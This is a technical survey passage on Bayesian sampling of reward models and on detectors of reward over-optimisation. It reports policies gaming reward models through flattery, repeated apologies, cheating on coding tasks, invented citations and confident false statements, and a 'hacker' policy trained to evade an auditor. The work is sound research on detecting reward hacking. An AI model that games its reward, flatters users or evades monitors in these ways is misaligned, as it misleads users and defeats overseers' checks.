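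$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{K}\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{mode } j] \qquad\qquad \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{mode } j]$$

Longer chains make the averages within each mode more accurate but do not change $n_j/K$, which the optimiser determined before sampling began.

A chain that does cross learns the weights from its crossings. In the long run it moves from mode A to mode B as often as it returns, so

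$$w_A\, q_{A \to B} = w_B\, q_{B \to A}$$

where $q$ is the chance per step of crossing from a given mode. If crossings into B are a quarter as frequent, per step spent in the mode of origin, as crossings back, B has a quarter of A's weight. If no crossings happen, both sides are zero and any weights satisfy the equation.

In the earlier example, a suspect response scored 2 in a mode of weight 0.8 and −3 in a mode of weight 0.2, and its correct penalised reward was −1.045. If three of five chains start and stay in the first mode and two in the second, the pooled samples give a mean of 0, a variance of 6.09 and a penalised reward of −3.045. One could instead weight the chains by the estimated volume under each peak, but an error of 3 in the natural logarithm of a volume changes the odds between the modes by a factor of about 20.

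### Sampling an image classifier at any cost

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran full HMC on networks of realistic design, without regard to practicality. Their main test used a 20-layer classifier trained on about 41,000 small images in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each sample took 70,248 updates, each using every training image. Three chains produced 720 samples in total. The computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the data, enough to train about 300,000 ordinary networks for 200 passes each.

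The chains mixed much better in their predictions than in their weights. The convergence check $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, but it was very large for some individual weights. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a chain jumped between isolated modes, and conclude that each chain explored a connected region containing many different functions.

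Their plots of the posterior support this. In a flat slice through three samples from one chain, the samples appear to sit on three separate peaks, but the chain moved between them by a route outside the slice. A high barrier on the straight line between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they are in separate modes.

But the evidence of good mixing comes mostly from familiar images. The table compares HMC with other methods on ordinary test images and on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. The last two columns give the share of images that each method labelled the same way as HMC. For HMC itself, they compare one chain with the other two.

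| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Same label as HMC, ordinary | Same label as HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |

HMC beat the ensemble by about one point on ordinary images, but on corrupted images it trailed the ensemble by six points and did no better than a single network. The HMC chains' predictions also agreed less often on corrupted images. Some of that drop is expected because the images are harder, but good mixing on familiar inputs evidently does not guarantee good mixing on unfamiliar ones. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that regions their chains never reached could hold most of the posterior.

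On ordinary images, the ensemble was more confident than HMC, which supports the suspicion that ensembles understate posterior uncertainty. The ensemble had 50 networks with independent starts, so it was far more varied than the usual five reward models fine-tuned from one network. But HMC was underconfident, since its predictions were right more often than its confidence implied. The ensemble's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy, so matching the posterior more closely would have made its uncertainty less accurate on these images.

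Izmailov and colleagues also used each method's confidence to detect images from other datasets. They scored detection by the chance that the method is less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. On photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. On images from 100 other classes of object, they scored 0.857 and 0.853. A specialised detector based on a network's internal features scored 0.991 and 0.882 on the same tests, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

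### Weights that the data leave free

The poor accuracy on corrupted images was surprising because researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for such inputs. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the low accuracy to weights that the training data do not constrain.

Their simplest example is a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. A first-layer weight $w$ attached to a corner pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. Write $W$ for all the other weights. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of them, then

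$$p(w, W \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid W)\, p(W)\, p(w) \;\propto\; p(W \mid D)\, p(w)$$

The posterior for $w$ is the same as its prior, no matter how many digits the network trains on. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks $w$ to zero, so the corner has no effect on the trained network's output. In a posterior sample, $w$ has a random value instead. If noise brightens the corner of a test image, every sample passes a random signal to the next layer.

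In a linear model, these random signals would cancel when the samples' predictions are averaged, but they do not cancel after passing through a rectified linear unit. Suppose a unit's other inputs sum to zero, the corner pixel has value $x > 0$, and $w$ has standard deviation $\tau$. The unit outputs $\max(0, wx)$, whose average is $\tau x/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,\tau x$. The averaged prediction therefore shifts even though $w$ is as likely to be negative as positive.

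Black corners are a special case of a fixed linear relation between the inputs. Any such relation leaves some combination of weights free, as with length and sources in the earlier example.

On clean images, the HMC samples of the 20-layer classifier were more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary trained network, but on the most heavily pixelated images they were right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. In the digit tests, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing on images with fog or extra brightness, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues made the samples more robust by giving the first-layer weights a much narrower prior in directions along which the training images hardly vary.

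This mechanism may also mean that SGLD did so well on corrupted images because it sampled the posterior less faithfully. Chains spread slowly in flat directions, so a short one may never have reached the full prior spread that reduced accuracy.

### Worse scores, better warnings?

As a policy is optimised, it produces responses unlike those in the preference data, so a reward model faces the same kind of shift. If the image results carry over, the average score over MCMC samples might be less accurate on these responses than an ordinary ensemble's average, which would give the policy more errors to exploit.

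Weights that the data leave free could also count in MCMC's favour. Accuracy tests measure only whether labels are correct, but an uncertainty penalty needs the samples to disagree wherever the data give no guidance, and free weights produce that disagreement. Suppose that no training response has a certain feature, that the prior for its weight has a standard deviation of 1, and that an optimised response has the feature with value 2. Ensemble members trained with weight decay all give the feature a weight near zero, so it adds almost no penalty. In a linear reward model, the feature's contribution to the reward would have a variance of 4 under exact posterior samples, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty would be 2. MCMC might therefore give better warning of over-optimisation, but this is an inference from image classifiers, and no known study has tested it on a reward model.

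Results from a language model provide some support. *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) reports that Duffield and colleagues sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3 with a mini-batch form of HMC. Sampling scored 0.95 at detecting unfamiliar text, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training, but its loss on English text was slightly worse, at 4.40 compared with 4.20. The comparison was with a single trained network, so an ensemble might have achieved some of the same improvement.

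The warning would respond to anything new, whether or not it made the answer worse, and the prior would determine its strength. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the penalty in the example falls from 2 to 0.02. A broad prior centred on zero would also be a strange choice for a language model, because every sample would assign random meanings to words that never appear in the comparisons, discarding what the model learned about them in pretraining. A prior centred on the pretrained weights avoids this, but the comparisons still don't determine how wide it should be.

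### Gains over plain ensembles

Sampling has become much faster since 2021. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) starts one chain from each ensemble member and uses a sampler that moves at constant speed, so the gradient changes only its direction. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two gradient calculations per step. On six small regression tasks, sampling took about one to four times as long as training the ensemble. On the two largest of these tasks, it was about eight or nine times faster than an earlier method based on HMC.

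That version still needed the whole dataset for every gradient. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to random batches in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*. Batch noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which biases the samples, so they rescale each weight by a running estimate of its noise. The chains still diverged on larger networks, so the final version adjusts its step size automatically and rejects any step whose numerical error is in roughly the worst 2%.

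The table shows both studies' gains on test data of the same kind as the training data. The log score is the average log probability the method gave to the right answer, so higher is better.

| Task | Weights | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, sampled | Log score, ensemble | Log score, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 61,706 | 91.8% | 92.5% | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| Film reviews | 106,190 | 78.6% | 78.8% | −0.507 | −0.491 |
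| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 90.0% | 91.4% | −0.303 | −0.260 |
| Ten-class photographs | 22 million | 76.9% | 77.3% | −0.986 | −0.771 |

Sampling improved the predicted probabilities more consistently than the accuracy. In *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026) found the same with a mini-batch form of HMC that needs no warm-up phase because it takes its step sizes from statistics the optimiser has already collected. Across five tasks, their best versions improved on plain ensembles by about 1.3% in prediction and 10% in uncertainty scores. A rival sampler that kept re-estimating the step sizes gained only 0.5% and 3.8%. Its estimates made the chains more alike, which Schlager and colleagues suggest hurt its performance.

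They describe each chain as exploring the basin around its own starting point. The variety between basins therefore still comes from the ensemble, and sampling adds variety within each basin. The method would probably explore only one basin if applied to a fine-tune ensemble of reward models, because the members share that basin.

The extra variety within basins does not always help. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested ensembles of up to 20 networks, with a Gaussian or a more flexible distribution around each member, on images, film reviews and molecules. The added spread improved single networks. With 10 or more members, plain ensembles generally predicted familiar data better, although the added spread still gave slightly better detection of unfamiliar data. In most of the image tests, shrinking the distributions improved predictions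 on familiar data.

This seems to conflict with the gains from sampling. The approximations may be the cause, since two of the three methods held every layer except the last fixed, which Jordahn and colleagues offer as one explanation. Network size could matter too. In a regression task from Sommer and Rügamer, an ensemble needed 35 members to match a single sampled chain, but the network had only three layers of 16 units.

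Jordahn and colleagues also fitted the weight of each ensemble member to predict validation data, and the weights were almost exactly equal. Pooling chains equally may therefore do little harm to predictions on familiar inputs. The posterior modes could still have very different weights, because a tiny difference in average loss can give one mode nearly all the probability, as in the earlier example with odds of $e^{50}$.

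### Weighting the samples

Sequential Monte Carlo can in principle assign those weights. It moves a population of networks in parallel, multiplies each one's weight by its likelihood, and replaces low-weight networks with copies of high-weight ones. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried the standard procedure, which introduces the likelihood gradually. One network ended up with almost all the weight, as one would expect from the odds of $e^{50}$.

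They avoided this collapse by raising the likelihood to the power $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The whole dataset then counts as much as one average example, and odds of $e^{50}$ become $e^{0.001}$. The networks count almost equally, but the distribution is much closer to the prior than to the posterior. Millard and colleagues found that performance on validation data could get worse if the sampler ran too long, as one would expect if the networks were drifting from their trained weights towards the prior.

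This method also predicted less accurately but estimated its uncertainty better. On CIFAR-10 it was 91.2% accurate, compared with 93.7% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks, and on a 100-class version it was 71.3% accurate, compared with 76.3%. Its confidence was better calibrated than the ensemble's on both, and its scores for detecting four kinds of unfamiliar image were 0.01 to 0.03 higher. Because the method does not target the true posterior, its better detection is not evidence for accurate sampling between modes. A deliberately widened distribution around trained networks may be enough to improve detection.

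### Using the samples during optimisation

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as training, once each chain has a good starting point. But every sampled network then has to process every input, which they estimate can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using one network. Reinforcement learning would need this extra computation for every response it scores. They recommend compressing the samples into a smaller set. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a chain on a large network has converged.

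A small set of samples is risky when a policy optimises against it, even if every sample is drawn exactly from the posterior. Suppose the data don't constrain the weights of two features, and two samples set them to $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The samples give different scores to a response that has only one of the features, but both give a score of 1 to a response with one unit of each. The variance for the second response is zero, although the data don't determine its reward.

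The problem grows with the number of free features. Suppose each of $S$ samples gives $d$ features independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, where $d$ is much larger than $S$. Some feature vector of length 1 then scores about $\tau\sqrt{d/S}$ under every sample. With 1,000 features, the score is about $10\tau$ under all 10 of 10 samples, while the full posterior for the same response has mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. This is a worst case, because a language model cannot adjust its features this freely. The last-layer Gaussian approximations described earlier avoid the problem because their variance formula covers every direction of the last-layer features.

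### Langevin sampling on a language reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used SGLD to sample the weights of a reward model with 9 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2. Their aim was to reduce the model's bias towards long and heavily formatted answers. The sampler stays close to the trained weights $w^*$, so it describes the region around a single solution.

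The samples predict what would happen if some training comparisons counted for more. Let $\phi(w)$ be the model's loss on a set of test comparisons, and let $\Delta L(w)$ be its loss on one training comparison minus its average training loss. Shifting a small share $h$ of the training weight onto that comparison multiplies the probability of each sample by $e^{-nh\,\Delta L(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. To first order, the average of $\phi$ then changes by

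$$-nh\ \mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \Delta L\big]$$

If the samples that do well on a training comparison also do well on the test set, giving that comparison more weight should lower the test loss. Wang and colleagues call the test loss's response to this change, apart from the factor $nh$, a *susceptibility*. They calculated it for every training comparison, chose new weights for the comparisons and retrained the model.

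The test set included hard comparisons, in which the worse answer is longer or more formatted, and easy comparisons, in which the better answer is longer or more formatted. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The same new weights reduced the bias in versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. A finer target raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points.

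The original accuracy averaged 42.4% over five training seeds, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the seeds shared a preference for style that made them wrong more often than right. Sampling near one solution still helped correct this, because the covariances showed which comparisons to reweight. Wang and colleagues did not use the spread of the samples as an uncertainty penalty.

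No known study samples several modes of a language reward model's posterior and tests whether doing so prevents over-optimisation. The closest work is Brown and colleagues' test of policies against posterior samples in Atari games, but their reward model was linear and its posterior had only one mode.

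## Disagreement as a detector of over-optimisation, and the errors it cannot show

Sampling more of the posterior would help against over-optimisation only if the samples disagreed about the responses that do the damage. Their disagreement has to work as a detector of a growing gap between proxy and gold reward. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's average proxy reward and $J(\pi)$ its average gold reward, on the same scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap as

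$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

and suggests subtracting the starting policy's gap, $g(\pi_0)$. A reward model that overrates every response by 2 has a gap of 2 before training begins, which is harmless if it stays at 2. The gap can also grow while answers improve, for instance if the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.

A warning of over-optimisation has to come early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a 476-step reinforcement learning run for a legal reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, so tracking only the distance from the starting policy would not have revealed the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a policy can exploit features such as a flattering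 tone with hardly any effect on the KL penalty.

A detector must also avoid flagging good new responses, which is hardest early on, when exploits are rare. Suppose it catches 79% of exploits and wrongly flags 6% of good responses. If 17% of responses are exploits, nearly three quarters of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are exploits, about one flag in nine is correct.

### The part of the error that disagreement measures

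Afrin and Shihab work out how much of an ensemble's error shows up as disagreement. Suppose that each of $J$ members makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, that the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, and that someone has already removed the prompt-level offsets. The error of the mean score then has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

and the average disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores for a response, is

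$$D = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The two add up to $\sigma^2$, because each member's error is the mean error plus a deviation from it. Disagreement measures only the deviations, which averaging removes. The mean error remains, and it is the part a policy can exploit.

With $J = 5$ members, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, the mean's error variance is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.84$ and the disagreement is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The ensemble reduces error variance only as much as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, or about 1.2, independent members would. Adding more members hardly helps, as the table shows.

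| Members | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement | Effective members | Bound at best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.23 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 2.58 |

The last column is an upper bound on how much the ensemble overstates the quality of the response it selects, on average. To derive it, Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean errors $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ candidates have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For any $\lambda > 0$,

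$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_k \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. For five members and 64 candidates, the bound is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.84 \times 4.16}$, or about 2.6. If the five members' errors were independent, it would be 1.3.

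The actual overstatement is usually smaller. If true quality also has variance 1 and everything is Gaussian, the five-member ensemble overstates the quality of its chosen response by about 0.35 on average at best-of-2 and by about 1.45 at best-of-64. The disagreement about the chosen response averages 0.16 in both cases. Selection uses only the mean score, and in this model the members' deviations from the mean are independent of it, so harder optimisation increases the overstatement without changing the disagreement.

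Real ensembles do better than this. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, disagreement nearly tripled as the policy optimised the mean score, so the members' errors must have differed more on the responses that the policy moved towards. The Gaussian model rules this out because it gives every response the same error distribution. Disagreement can warn of over-optimisation only if the members' errors differ more on unfamiliar responses.

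### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover the shared error from the scores. Write member $j$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_j$ is the member's offset for the prompt and $e_j$ is its error on the response. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the candidate responses. Replace $q$ with $q + h$ and every $e_j$ with $e_j - h$. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does anything that one could calculate from the scores, including the disagreement. But the error of the mean has changed by $h$.

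Suppose five reward models all score a bulleted answer at 3. The answer may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 0 and all five may overrate it by 3. Telling these cases apart requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors behave. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. A shared error of 3 with no disagreement would violate this assumption.

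Afrin and Shihab apply their proof to panels of trained judges, but the proof does not depend on the number of members or where they came from, so it holds equally for 100,000 MCMC samples. These samples share the same preference data, likelihood, prior and architecture, and can all be wrong in the same direction.

Posterior samples come with an assumption that ordinary ensemble members lack. If the prior and the likelihood are correct, the true reward function is distributed like one more draw from the posterior. Let $V$ be the posterior variance of a response's score. A sample's error, its score minus the true reward, then has variance $2V$. Any two samples' errors share the true reward, so their covariance is $V$ and their correlation is 0.5. With many samples, the disagreement correctly estimates the variance of the mean's error, because both equal $V$.

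Combined with Afrin and Shihab's formulas, this implies that a large ensemble understates its uncertainty if its members' errors have a correlation above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the error variance of the mean is four times the disagreement. But measuring the correlation requires knowing the true quality of some responses.

### Perfect samples from the wrong posterior

Biased labels can make a perfectly sampled posterior confident and wrong. Suppose annotators choose a padded version of an answer over a concise one 60% of the time, although careful readers would prefer the concise one. After 10,000 such comparisons, the posterior for the difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. Zero is about 20 standard deviations from the mean, so practically every sample gives the padded answer the higher score.

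*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this kind of bias by writing the learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $s$ is a feature that the preference data reward but that does not make an answer acceptable. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a concise answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0.54, while a padded one with $q = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.76. The paper includes an example in which such a reward appears to predict quality during training, yet optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

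The likelihood can be wrong even if the labels are unbiased, because the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood treats every comparison as independent. Suppose the 10,000 comparisons came from only 20 annotators, whose individual rates of choosing the padded answer vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. As an estimate of what people in general prefer, the observed 60% then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, but the likelihood implies 0.5 points. Exact sampling would reproduce this ninefold overconfidence.

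More data does not necessarily help either. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of Bayesian reinforcement learning, points out that even with infinite data, a posterior can have the wrong width and centre on the wrong answer if the likelihood is wrong. The error distributions in its tests varied widely between environments, so the usual Gaussian likelihood could not have suited them all. For reward models, Hahami and colleagues object to recording a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, and recommend training on the annotators' degree of confidence.

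### What better sampling could still expose

Some errors look shared only because the ensemble covers too little of the posterior. The suspect response from earlier scored about 2 in the main mode and −3 in a smaller one. If the smaller mode is right, five members confined to the main mode all overrate the response by about 5 and hardly disagree. In a sample from the full posterior, one reward function in five scores it about −3, so the disagreement is large. The identification proof still applies to both sets of scores, but only the second includes evidence that the response may be overrated.

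*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar case for Bayesian methods in general. It argues that models trained to find a single best fit are sometimes overconfident, which lets an optimiser discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model. It proposes training one network to generate competing explanations of the data, rather than sampling network weights.

Whether sampling exposes an error depends on what the comparisons contain. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, after which the policy apologised persistently and training collapsed. If apologies in the training data nearly always came with politeness, a reward function that valued only politeness would fit about as well, and a good sampler should find it. But if the annotators favoured apologies, and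 in 100 comparisons that preference improved the fit by 0.1 nats each, a function that ignored apologies would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less probable. The data leave some weights free, which makes sampled networks vary on unfamiliar inputs, but this variation would not expose the error because the data determine the weight on apologies.

Tests of existing reward models suggest that many errors are not fully shared. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models from five families on pairs consisting of a good response and one designed to exploit reward models. On average, the models preferred the good response in 68 to 84% of pairs, but each had at least one weak category. In a category called "hedge stripping", one model chose correctly in 21% of pairs and another in 40%. Since the weaknesses varied between models and categories, a mixed ensemble would probably disagree about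 many of these exploits. However, the averages do not show how often all eight models failed on the same pair. Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every member of a pretrain ensemble rewarded, so some errors persist even when the models in an ensemble differ.

### Measuring shared error with outside evidence

Afrin and Shihab audited openly available reward models, measuring quality with another reward model or a checkable answer. One audit compared a single reward model with a panel of four from three families, on responses from two small language models. The panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent reward models. At best-of-32, using the panel reduced the overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the selected response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from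 1.72 to 1.45, respectively.

An effective size of 1.5 out of 4 implies an error correlation of about 0.55, not far above the 0.5 expected of a calibrated posterior. This suggests that the panel's disagreement was about the right size, but the evidence is weak because quality was measured with a reward model that could have shared the panel's errors. The panel was also more varied than a fine-tune ensemble.

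To test how errors grow with search, the audit measured the largest error among $K$ candidates for an ensemble of two. This error averaged 0.17 at $K = 2$ and 1.02 at $K = 32$. The audit gives only one overall figure for disagreement, 0.176, slightly above the 0.147 its formula predicted. Without figures for each $K$, it does not show whether disagreement grew as fast as the error.

Their best-controlled audit used five reward models and all 31 possible ensembles of them. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and the ensembles chose among them. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score of all five models gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time. Subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement from the mean gave 10.8%, which is well within the margin of error. Averaging five models beat using one by 2.8 percentage points and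 clearly reduced the overstatement. Only 3% of the solutions were correct, so the test had little power to detect small differences between selection rules.

Noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error shared by all members. If the measure is $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, every member's apparent error includes $-\eta$. This adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent error variance of the mean without changing the disagreement.

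Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two measures of quality, which they call anchors, whose errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent of each other and of the ensemble's error $\bar e$. They multiply the two apparent errors and average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

The other terms average to zero. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose to 1.626 as its noise increased, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at about 0.62.

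Finding suitable anchors is harder in practice. Two reward models from different families, used as anchors, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Afrin and Shihab therefore confirmed the correction only in simulation. They also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the overstatement. With 80 problems, the limit was valid but too loose to be useful, because the allowance for sampling error was 0.61 and the typical estimated variance was 0.017. Tightening it would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

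### Distance from familiar responses

Other detectors use a reward model's internal features instead of comparing several models' scores. The identification limit applies to them too, because replacing $q$ with $q + h$ also leaves the features unchanged. They overcome it by assuming that exploits produce unusual features, or by learning from examples that someone has checked.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) assume that exploits look unusual. They train a second network to predict the reward model's features on ordinary responses, then subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from the reward. This error is small for responses like those the network trained on and large for unusual ones. They tested the method on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at best-of-512.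 With the penalty, it was 81.1% at best-of-512.

Using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most predictable response, did almost as well, at 80.3%, and did better than the combination on two harder test sets. On one of them, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy at best-of-512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination and 22.1% with the penalty alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from preferring typical answers. That works for mathematics problems if typical answers are often right, but it could hold back a policy that was learning to write something better than usual.

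Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the reward model itself to discard information that does not help to predict preferences. They then measure how far a response's features $s$ lie from those of the starting policy's responses, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

If those features are Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a known distribution, and a cut-off can flag 1% of the starting policy's own responses. Across four language models, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as exploits appeared. Miao and colleagues use this share to decide when to stop training. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate exploitation, so the method requires Miao and colleagues' special reward-model training.

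These tests had no gold reward. GPT-4 identified the exploits from a list of known habits, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results do not show whether the method catches exploits that GPT-4 would miss.

Distance also stops being informative once every response is unfamiliar. *CoRe* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video whose features separated real from generated clips almost perfectly, with only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated clips all received high rewards, in a region where the reward model had no training data. A distance detector would flag all of them, good and bad. The problem is milder for language responses. The proxy that Dai and colleagues tested was less accurate on unfamiliar responses, but it still ranked about 60% of such pairs correctly in all three runs.

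### Learning from exploits and altering responses

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, the auditor, on examples of exploits. A second policy, the hacker, learns to get high rewards while evading the auditor, and the auditor in turn learns to recognise the hacker's latest exploits from the reward model's features. In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high rewards, the average proxy reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the first group and 0.21 for the second.

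When Beigi and colleagues used the auditor to reduce the reward of suspect responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cheated on 18% of coding tasks, compared with 57% with ordinary PPO and 41% with the mean of a reward-model ensemble. The rate was 36% with Bukharin and colleagues' method, which retrains the reward model on responses that two models disagree about. Beigi and colleagues attribute this method's weaker result to errors that the two models share because they were trained on the same data. The auditor also relied on outside information, because Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of good responses against task-specific measures of quality.

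The auditor wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of genuine responses and missed 5 to 9% of exploits. In another evaluation, the chance that it ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit was 0.82, which is too low to fit those error rates, so the two results presumably come from test sets of different difficulty. That chance fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when the auditor was transferred to or from coding. Beigi and colleagues add that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy. Posterior samples would also share those faults.

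Perturbation tests alter a response and watch how its score changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, change the format while keeping the meaning, then paraphrase the content while keeping the format. If the score falls by $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ respectively, they flag the response when

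$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}} > 0.6$$

In their examples, a clear summary lost 0.08 from the first change and 0.15 from the second. Its ratio was 0.35, so it passed.

The full system combines this perturbation test with a check on reasoning and a tracker of how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings. On 1,200 examples labelled by people, it scored 0.734 on F1, which combines the share of exploits caught with the share of flags that are correct. Disagreement within a reward-model ensemble was a respectable detector here, scoring 0.687, only slightly below the 0.694 of the system without the perturbation test. The full system gave its warning a median of three checkpoints, out of ten, before people noticed a decline in quality.

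Akter and colleagues also built exploits that do not depend on format. The table shows the percentage that each method caught.

| Exploit | Perturbation test | Correlation with human ratings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4 | 48.2 | 79.1 |
| Confident false statements | 14.2 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| Invented citations | 18.3 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

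The perturbation test misses most false statements because changing the format does not remove them. Human ratings can expose such exploits even when every reward model makes the same mistake, provided the raters do not make it too. Akter and colleagues do not report how ensemble disagreement performed on these three kinds of exploit.
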